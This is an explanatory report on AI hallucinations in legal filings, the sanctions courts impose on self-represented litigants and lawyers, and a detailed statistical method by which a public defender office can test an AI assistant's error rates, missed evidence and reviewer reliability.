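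Lynn White, a California tenant who had lost her eviction trial, won her appeal using ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity, according to Futurism's *Pro Se Can You See*. She said she could never have won without AI. But journalists rarely hear from tenants who followed a chatbot's advice and lost their homes, so such stories cannot show how often that advice works.

### Fines, warnings and dismissals

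Judges generally treat self-represented litigants more leniently than lawyers when they cite invented cases, at least for a first offence. Bloomberg Law reported that a judge in Oklahoma fined Oscar Brownfield, a substitute teacher, $500 for filing a motion with fictitious cases, after a school district had asked for $7,000. Brownfield had already spent $1,800 on a course that covered AI hallucinations. Internetcases' *Pro se litigant cited AI hallucinated cases* describes a bankruptcy judge who imposed no penalty on a debtor who admitted using AI, but said that people without lawyers must check their citations too. By contrast, The Indiana Lawyer's *AI use by pro se litigants presents challenges for courts* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Indiana recommended fining a lawyer $15,000 for citing nonexistent cases on three occasions.

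New York's state courts follow a similar pattern. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) counted at least 13 cases involving AI mistakes in a year, six with self-represented litigants, and found that judges were not imposing big fines on those litigants.

Damien Charlotin's database allows a rough national comparison between self-represented litigants and lawyers. Strom reported that by March 2026 it listed at least 24 self-represented Americans who had been ordered to pay money since mid-2023. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) reports 97 monetary sanctions in 2025, when there were 308 incidents involving self-represented litigants and 208 involving lawyers. Even if all 24 orders came in 2025, they would amount to 8% of the self-represented incidents, and the other 73 sanctions would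 amount to about 35% of the lawyers' incidents. The two counts date from different months and the first may be incomplete, but the gap is wide.

The leniency usually ends after a warning. In August 2025 a federal judge in Michigan told Paul Kimmel, who was defending himself against a tax company, to verify his citations. By November he had cited dozens more fake or misrepresented cases, and the judge ordered him to pay $2,900, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* (2025). The largest penalty in the database in March was more than $66,000, against a man who kept filing fake citations after apologising for them and said he was training five others to bring similar lawsuits.

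Courts can also restrict filing. In November 2026, a Florida appeals court prohibited a disbarred lawyer from filing on his own behalf in his case after he allegedly "flooded" the trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). In British Columbia, Justice Susan Griffin warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to such filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*).

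Mealey's *Pro Se AI Briefing Errors Met With Varying Outcomes* (2026) describes three state appeals in which one court gave a warning, another awarded thousands of dollars in legal fees and the third dismissed the case. A person with a good claim may lose far more from a dismissal than from the fees. Warning people before punishing them is fair, because many do not know that a chatbot can invent a case. Courts could print that warning on the form people fill in when they first file.

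### Does AI narrow the gap or widen it?

The argument that AI narrows the gap starts with people who cannot get a lawyer at any price. Nan Zhong approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before suing four universities that had rejected his son, and none would take the case. He used AI instead, and in August 2026 he partly defeated a university's attempt to have one lawsuit dismissed. Zhong, who speaks English as a second language, told Law360 Pulse that AI was "a game changer". Cohen-Sasson points out that being heard has value even for someone who loses.

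But Zhong is a software engineering manager at Google, and he may be more typical of the new plaintiffs than a legal aid client would be. The share of self-represented plaintiffs who asked the court to waive the filing fee because they could not afford it fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release. Poor people still seem to have gained access to court, though less than others did. Applied to Cohen-Sasson's average filing counts, those shares give roughly 1,760 cases with a waiver request per quarter before the release and 2,310 after, a rise of about 31%, while cases without a request rose by about 72%.

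A British survey found a similar pattern. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, by the law reform charity JUSTICE, found that about one in six people with a recent legal dispute had asked a chatbot about it. They were younger than those who had not, and more likely to be male and employed. Only 6% of them relied on the chatbot alone, and most also used other help. JUSTICE worries that the gap may be widening for people who don't use chatbots. It recruited people through an online survey panel, which leaves out those who rarely use the internet, so the real difference is probably larger.

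AI can also help landlords and debt collectors, who file the same kind of case repeatedly and can spread the cost of setting up a system over thousands of lawsuits, while a tenant has to learn everything for one. Georgetown Law says there is evidence that debt collectors already use AI to file in state courts. If cheaper paperwork led Los Angeles landlords to file 20% more evictions, the default rate would have to fall from 33% to about 28% to keep the number of tenants who lose by default the same, and a chatbot can help only those who open the notice and ask.

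Legal aid's funders, like Miami's, might treat software as a reason to pay for fewer lawyers. In a randomised trial in Massachusetts, published in 2013 and cited by Shah and Levy, all the tenants got help with court forms, and some were also offered a lawyer. About two thirds of those offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with one third of the rest. An AI assistant may work better than the help with forms did. But until someone repeats the trial with a chatbot, a legal aid office should use AI to reach the people it now turns away, and keep its lawyers for the tenants it already represents.

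## How to test an assistant when an error can cost a client's liberty

An office that gives its lawyers an AI assistant needs to know how often the assistant makes mistakes that could hurt a client, and how many of those mistakes the lawyers will catch. Published tests show how to run a test and how much the result depends on the questions and on what counts as an error, but they cannot give a defender office these figures for its own cases.

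### The Stanford audit of 2024

The best-known error rate for commercial legal AI, usually quoted as 17 to 34%, comes from an audit at Stanford University. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put the range at 17% to 33%. They registered 202 questions in advance, so that they could not later drop any that spoiled the result:

- 80 on general legal research, including old bar exam questions;
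- 70 on law that differs between courts or has recently changed;
- 30 on simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion;
- 22 with a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that mere negligence by the government can violate due process.

People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. They called an answer a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the point, and incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no sources.

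| Product, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | About 20% | 62% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same 17% hallucination rate in the table, but a lawyer could trust Lexis+ AI's answers much more. Excluding incomplete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinations (17 ÷ 82), compared with about 45% of Ask Practical Law AI's (17 ÷ 38). A seller can lower a product's error rate by making it decline more questions, so a test should report the hallucination rate both with and without incomplete answers.

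Many of the errors involved real cases. One Lexis+ AI answer stated that police could search a car without a warrant for a driver's identity papers, relying on the California decision *Arturo D.* The answer cited *People v. Lopez*, which had overruled *Arturo D.* A defender who trusted the answer might not have challenged an illegal search.

Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, fairly complained that the first version of the paper tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only how-to guides and templates, instead of the company's main research tool. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that the company had refused three requests for access to the main tool, according to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the main tool hallucinated almost twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.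 The company answered that its own tests, based on how customers use the product, showed about 90% accuracy, as Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) reported.

Both figures could be right. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and say their rates do not estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. But neither figure helps a public defender much, because a defender's everyday questions may differ from those of Westlaw's average customer.

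LexisNexis objected that the researchers had defined hallucination too widely and tested a version it replaced in late April 2024. The company said in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that its promise was "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". The answer about *Arturo D.* would meet that promise, because *Lopez* is a real case. The wider definition is the right one for a defender's office. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) makes that definition more exact by saying a grader should ask whether the source supports the claim for this court, at this date and at this stage of a case.

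The audit is out of date because both companies have since released new products, but newer tools still make mistakes. In April 2026, a federal appeals court in *United States v. Farris* found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?*. One brief cannot show how common such errors are.

### What later tests added

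The Stanford audit did not compare AI tools with lawyers working alone, but Vals AI's *VLAIR* did in July 2025, using 200 research questions from large law firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. Accuracy made up half of each score, sources 40% and presentation 10%. Three legal AI products and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78%, while lawyers without AI scored 69%.

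An AI score of 76% is hard to judge without the lawyers' score of 69% for comparison. The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, and scores fell by an average of 14 points when a question involved the law of more than one place. Sellers could withdraw a product before publication, and the market leaders were missing, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. The results therefore cover only products whose makers were willing to have them published.

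An office should also count errors by whole answer or document, because one false claim can defeat a motion. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems that search legal texts and then write an answer. In the best one, only 1.5% of individual claims about European data protection law were wrong or unsupported, yet 20% of answers contained at least one such claim. An average answer had about 18 claims. If each independently had a 1.5% chance of being wrong, about 24% of answers would contain at least one error (1 − 0.985^18).

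That system used the language model GPT-5. When Das and colleagues paired GPT-5 with a different search method, 36% of the answers on the same law contained an error. An office therefore has to test the complete product rather than rely on the model's reputation.

Thomson Reuters has since published its own test of CoCounsel. In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026), experienced lawyers reviewed CoCounsel's work on 50 tasks that would each take a lawyer about six hours, and judged it better than an expert's model answer on nearly 40% of them. This is impressive for work that took under eight minutes, but the company was testing its own product, and the figure does not measure how many of the other answers contained a serious mistake. Alexander now agrees with the Stanford researchers that a real case cited for something it does not support can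 be more dangerous than an invented one.

None of these tests focused on criminal defence, and results may not carry over from other fields. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), criminal procedure had the highest share of false references to laws and precedents of any subject, at 41.4%. The study mainly tested OpenAI's o3, now an old model, on Japanese law, but the result is a good reason to test criminal law separately.

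### How often a model guesses

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. Its AA-Omniscience test asks hard factual questions in six fields, including law, and the model may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the result as

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

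Leading models' rates differed widely in autumn 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%, one of the two lowest. Other scores that Artificial Analysis publishes imply a rate of about 57% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the model with the most correct answers. It got 79% of the questions right, and its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) was 67. It was therefore wrong on about 12% of all questions (79 − 67), which is 57% of the 21% it did not get right.

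A rate of 57% does not mean that 57% of all the model's answers are wrong, because the formula leaves out every correct answer. To get from the rate to the share of all questions that a model gets wrong, we need its accuracy as well:

share wrong = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy).

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. This means it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, or about 49% of all questions. The Decoder explains that a high hallucination rate is a sign of overconfidence rather than ignorance. A model that knew 30% of the answers but had a hallucination rate of 10% would be wrong on 7% of the questions and leave most of them unanswered.

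A low rate of guessing is useful to a defender, because when the assistant says it has no answer, the lawyer knows to go back to the database. But the test runs without outside sources, so its results don't show how often the same model will guess inside a legal product that searches for cases first.

### Building a test from the office's own work

New Jersey's defender office had the right idea when it tried out tools on its lawyers' own questions. A fuller test could go like this:

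1. Collect tasks from closed cases, such as research questions, transcripts to summarise and recordings in which lawyers already know the important moments.
2. Add some traps, including overruled cases, false premises and questions that no authority answers.
3. Randomly choose which lawyers do each task with the assistant and which do it the way the office works now. Record the time each group takes, including checking.
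4. Remove anything that shows who used the assistant, and give each piece of work to two experienced reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements.
5. Before anyone sees the results, write down what counts as each kind of error and what result would make the office reject the tool.

Closed files have an advantage over published decisions, which a model may have seen in training. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) found that the strongest models, given only a case's citation, could pick its holding from five options about three times in four. A test on famous cases therefore partly measures memory. Closed files are still confidential, so the office must remove identifying details or use only a tool it has already cleared for client data.

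Demir's main experiment shows why the test needs questions without an answer. Each of its 5,314 items was a passage from a court opinion with the description of a cited case removed, and the model had to choose the right description or say that none fitted. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the right description with a similar one from another case. The six ordinary language models still chose a description in 38% to 86% of those items. Most were small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the best current assistants may do better, but an office would have to test them on such questions to know.

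If members of the public will use the assistant, the test should also include questions in their own words. Das and colleagues generally found fewer errors on questions typical of legal experts than on those typical of ordinary citizens or officials. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) suggests one reason: a model may accept a layperson's mistaken idea of the law and base its answer on it.

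Reviewers also need clear rules. Researchers often measure agreement between reviewers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if they agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.77 in the Stanford audit. It was 0.36 when Stammbach and colleagues asked an independent reader to repeat some of their judgements about which passages were relevant to a defender's search, mostly because that reader was more lenient. An office whose reviewers disagree that much cannot tell whether a change in a tool's score comes from the tool or the reviewer.

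The next job is to rank the errors. Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, complained on behalf of Thomson Reuters that critics count errors without asking how much harm they do. He has a point, even though a seller benefits from it. A defender's office could use three classes:

| Class | Example | Can the office put it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | A summary omits a call that supports an alibi, and the client pleads guilty | Rarely, because nobody may ever notice |
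| Serious | A wrong deadline makes the client lose an appeal | Sometimes, if a court allows a late appeal |
| Correctable | A draft brief cites a real case that does not support the argument | Usually, until the court decides |
| Minor | A search returns an irrelevant passage | Yes, in seconds |

How serious an error is depends on how the output is used. A wrong date in a chronology may be minor in one case but serious in another, where it destroys an alibi. Reviewers should therefore grade each error by what would have happened if nobody had caught it.

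Some safeguards replace one kind of error with another, and the office has to decide how to trade them off. In Demir's experiment, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong description in 18.4% of items and needlessly said that none fitted in 3.0%. Demir then accepted its answer only when a second, much cheaper model agreed. Wrong choices fell to 9.4%, but unnecessary reviews by a person rose to 12.7%. If one wrong choice does as much harm as *k* unnecessary reviews, the second model is worth using when

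9.4 × *k* + 12.7 < 18.4 × *k* + 3.0,

so *k* must be greater than about 1.1. A false citation in a criminal brief surely costs more than 1.1 extra look-ups.

A small office will struggle to prove that its lawyers make fewer serious errors with the assistant than without it. Suppose they make such errors in 4% of tasks now and would make them in 2% with the assistant. The office would need to test about 1,100 tasks with the assistant and 1,100 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Several offices that use the same assistant could share the work, as long as each adds questions on its own state's law.

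### What 300 trials without a serious error prove

Suppose an office runs 300 tasks and finds no serious error. The true rate could still be above zero, because rare errors may not turn up in a small sample. If the tool makes a serious error with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in 300 is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

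(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

If a test finds no serious errors, dividing three by the number of trials gives an upper limit on the error rate with about 95% confidence. A rate of 1% would mean 150 serious errors a year in an office that uses the tool in 15,000 cases. If a reviewer caught 90% of them, 15 clients could still lose their liberty because of an error.

The real number may be much lower, even zero. The upper bound is the highest rate consistent with the test results at this level of confidence. To lower the bound to 0.1%, or 15 errors before review, the office would need about 3,000 trials without a serious error. If one such error had turned up in the original 300 trials, the bound would have been about 1.6%, or 237 cases.

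The trials must also be independent. Thirty questions about each of ten files are not 300 independent trials, because a bad scan or an unusual charge could spoil every answer about a file. The tasks should come from many different cases, in roughly the mix that the office handles.

### Finding what the tool left out

Measuring missed evidence takes a separate calculation, because reviewers see only what the tool flags. Suppose the office splits a client's recorded jail calls into 20,000 short clips and the tool flags 400. A lawyer listens to all 400 and finds that 200 are relevant. That is a good use of the lawyer's time, but the office still doesn't know how many of the other 19,600 clips are relevant.

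The lawyer therefore listens to a random sample of 300 unflagged clips, and none is relevant. As before, the upper bound is about 1%, and 1% of 19,600 is 196. There could be up to about 196 relevant clips that the tool did not flag. The share of relevant clips it found could then be as low as

200 ÷ (200 + 196) = 51%.

The tool may have missed half of the relevant clips even if a sample contains none. To show with 95% confidence that it found at least 90% of them, the lawyer would have to rule out 23 or more missed clips. That takes a random sample of about 2,400 clips, none of them relevant. If each clip lasts a minute, the lawyer would need to listen for 40 hours instead of five.

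Even so, the tool may be well worth using. If 396 of the 20,000 clips are relevant, a lawyer who listened to 400 random clips would expect to find about eight, but with the tool the lawyer found 200. The lawyer must not tell the client that the calls contain nothing else. If a case depends on one conversation, somebody should listen to every call with that person or from that week, whether or not the tool flags it.

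The office can test the tool itself with less work by using closed cases. If lawyers listened to all the recordings in several of these cases and noted 60 important moments, the office can run the same recordings through the tool and count how many of those moments it finds. If it finds all 60, its miss rate is probably no higher than about 5%. The lawyers may have missed some moments too, so someone should also review anything new that the tool flags.

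### Reviewers who trust the assistant too much

The 90% catch rate for reviewers was generous. In the Los Angeles food benefits experiment, caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion got even easy questions right only 30% of the time. If defenders caught 30% of the 150 errors in the example, 105 would remain. Defenders who open the original file will probably do better than caseworkers answering short questions, but an office should not assume so.

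When an assistant is usually right, reviewers tend to check it less, which psychologists call automation bias. The mistakes that get past the tool's own safeguards may also be the most plausible ones, and so the hardest for a person to spot. A reviewer who catches 90% of obvious errors may catch far fewer of these. Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide too, since in the experiment on general questions described earlier, seeing a model's answer raised people's confidence more than their accuracy.

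An office can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in practice documents. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tests AI citation checkers on errors that an office could also use: a case that does not exist, a real citation with the wrong name, a wrong page, an altered quotation and a misstated holding. Defenders should also test for omissions from a summary. If reviewers find 27 of 30 planted errors, they catch 90%, but with so small a sample their true rate could be as low as 76%. At that rate, they would miss 36 of 150 errors.

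Reviewers might catch more errors if they wrote down their own answer before seeing the assistant's, checked some files from beginning to end without the summary, and had a realistic amount of time from their supervisors for each document. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) proposes software that points reviewers to possible omissions and unsupported claims. None of these changes seems to have had a published trial with public defenders, so an office should plant errors before and after making a change to see whether it helps.

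AI can help check work, but it cannot replace the reviewer. In the test by Liu and colleagues, a GPT-5 agent that could search legal databases found 84% of the planted citation errors, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. Based on its overall score, roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Reviewers who see that many false alarms may start to ignore correct warnings. According to Stammbach and colleagues, 85% of the defenders in the Princeton interviews doubted that AI could reliably verify research.

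### Dialects and languages

A good average can hide a bad result for one group of clients. Suppose 30 of the 300 test recordings are in Haitian Creole and the rest are in English. If the tool makes no serious errors, the upper bound is 1% for the whole set but almost 10% for Haitian Creole alone. To be as sure about Creole-speaking clients, the office would need 300 Creole recordings.

Because of the dialect bias that Cheong and colleagues warn about, an office should test the summary as well as the transcript. It could give the assistant two versions of the same statement, one in African American English and one in standard English, and check whether the summaries differ in tone or in what they present as suspicious.

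The test recordings should resemble the real ones, including calls on jail phone lines, people talking over each other and speakers who change language mid-sentence. Reviewers must know the dialect or language well. They should separately count errors in words that change meaning, such as "not", names, times and places. The office should compare the results with the work of its current interpreters and transcribers, who also make mistakes.

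If the office cannot find enough recordings in a language, it can still let lawyers use the tool to decide what to listen to first. But it should not let them rely on the transcript or decide that a recording is irrelevant until someone who speaks the language has listened to it.

### Testing again after an update

An assistant can get worse from one version to the next. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight versions of ChatGPT's default model and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of invented citations fell from around 25% in early versions to 1.23% in a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1. If errors are independent, that increase raises the chance of at least one invented citation in a 20-citation brief from 22% to 74%. OpenAI has since released newer models, so these figures may not apply to today's ChatGPT, but they are a reason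 to retest.

Magesh and colleagues noticed answers changing during their few weeks of testing and could not tell whether the seller had changed the language model or something else. A defender's office cannot tell either unless its contract requires the seller to announce changes to the model, the search method or the document collection.

A short test after each update can catch a large drop in quality. Suppose the office gives the assistant drafting requests from old cases and gets back 50 citations. If the assistant invents 6.57% of its citations, the office has a 97% chance of seeing at least one invented case. At a rate of 1.23%, the chance is still nearly half, so a single invented case should lead to a larger test rather than an immediate ban. The office should also replace some of the tasks each time, because a seller that has seen a question can fix that one answer without fixing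 the underlying problem.

### Incident logs and rules for stopping

Once the lawyers are using the assistant, the office needs a log of its errors, including those that someone caught in time. A useful entry records:

- the product version, the task, the instructions and the output;
- what the original source says;
- how serious the error was and who found it;
- whether it reached a client, a prosecutor or a court;
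- which other cases might contain the same error.

The last item matters most to clients who don't yet know about a problem. If a fault in an update makes the tool drop the word "never" from one transcript, the office should recheck the other transcripts that version produced. The log will contain confidential information, so it belongs in the same protected system as the case files. Staff must be able to report a mistake without fear of punishment.

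A log contains only the errors that somebody noticed. To find others, the office could pick 25 uses of the tool at random each month and check them fully against the sources. After a year it would have another 300 trials, this time from real work.

Before the office starts using the tool, while nobody depends on it, the office should agree on rules for when to stop. It could suspend a use the day a serious error reaches a client or a court, and keep it suspended until someone has found the cause. It could do the same if the seller changes the product without notice, if the tool fails its test in one language, or if the share of errors that reviewers catch falls below an agreed level.

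For the random checks, a reasonable rule would be to stop using the tool after two serious errors in any 300 uses, even if reviewers caught both. This rule would stop a tool with a true serious-error rate of 1% about 80% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% only about 4% of the time. Stopping after one error would catch more bad tools, but it would also reject a tool with a rate of 0.1% about a quarter of the time.

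Suspending the search tool can also hurt clients, because lawyers may miss evidence in recordings they have no time to play. The office should decide in advance which recordings lawyers would review first without the tool, and which hearings they would ask a judge to postpone. If the cause of a problem is clear, the office should suspend the tool only for the affected task or language. Otherwise, it should suspend the whole product.
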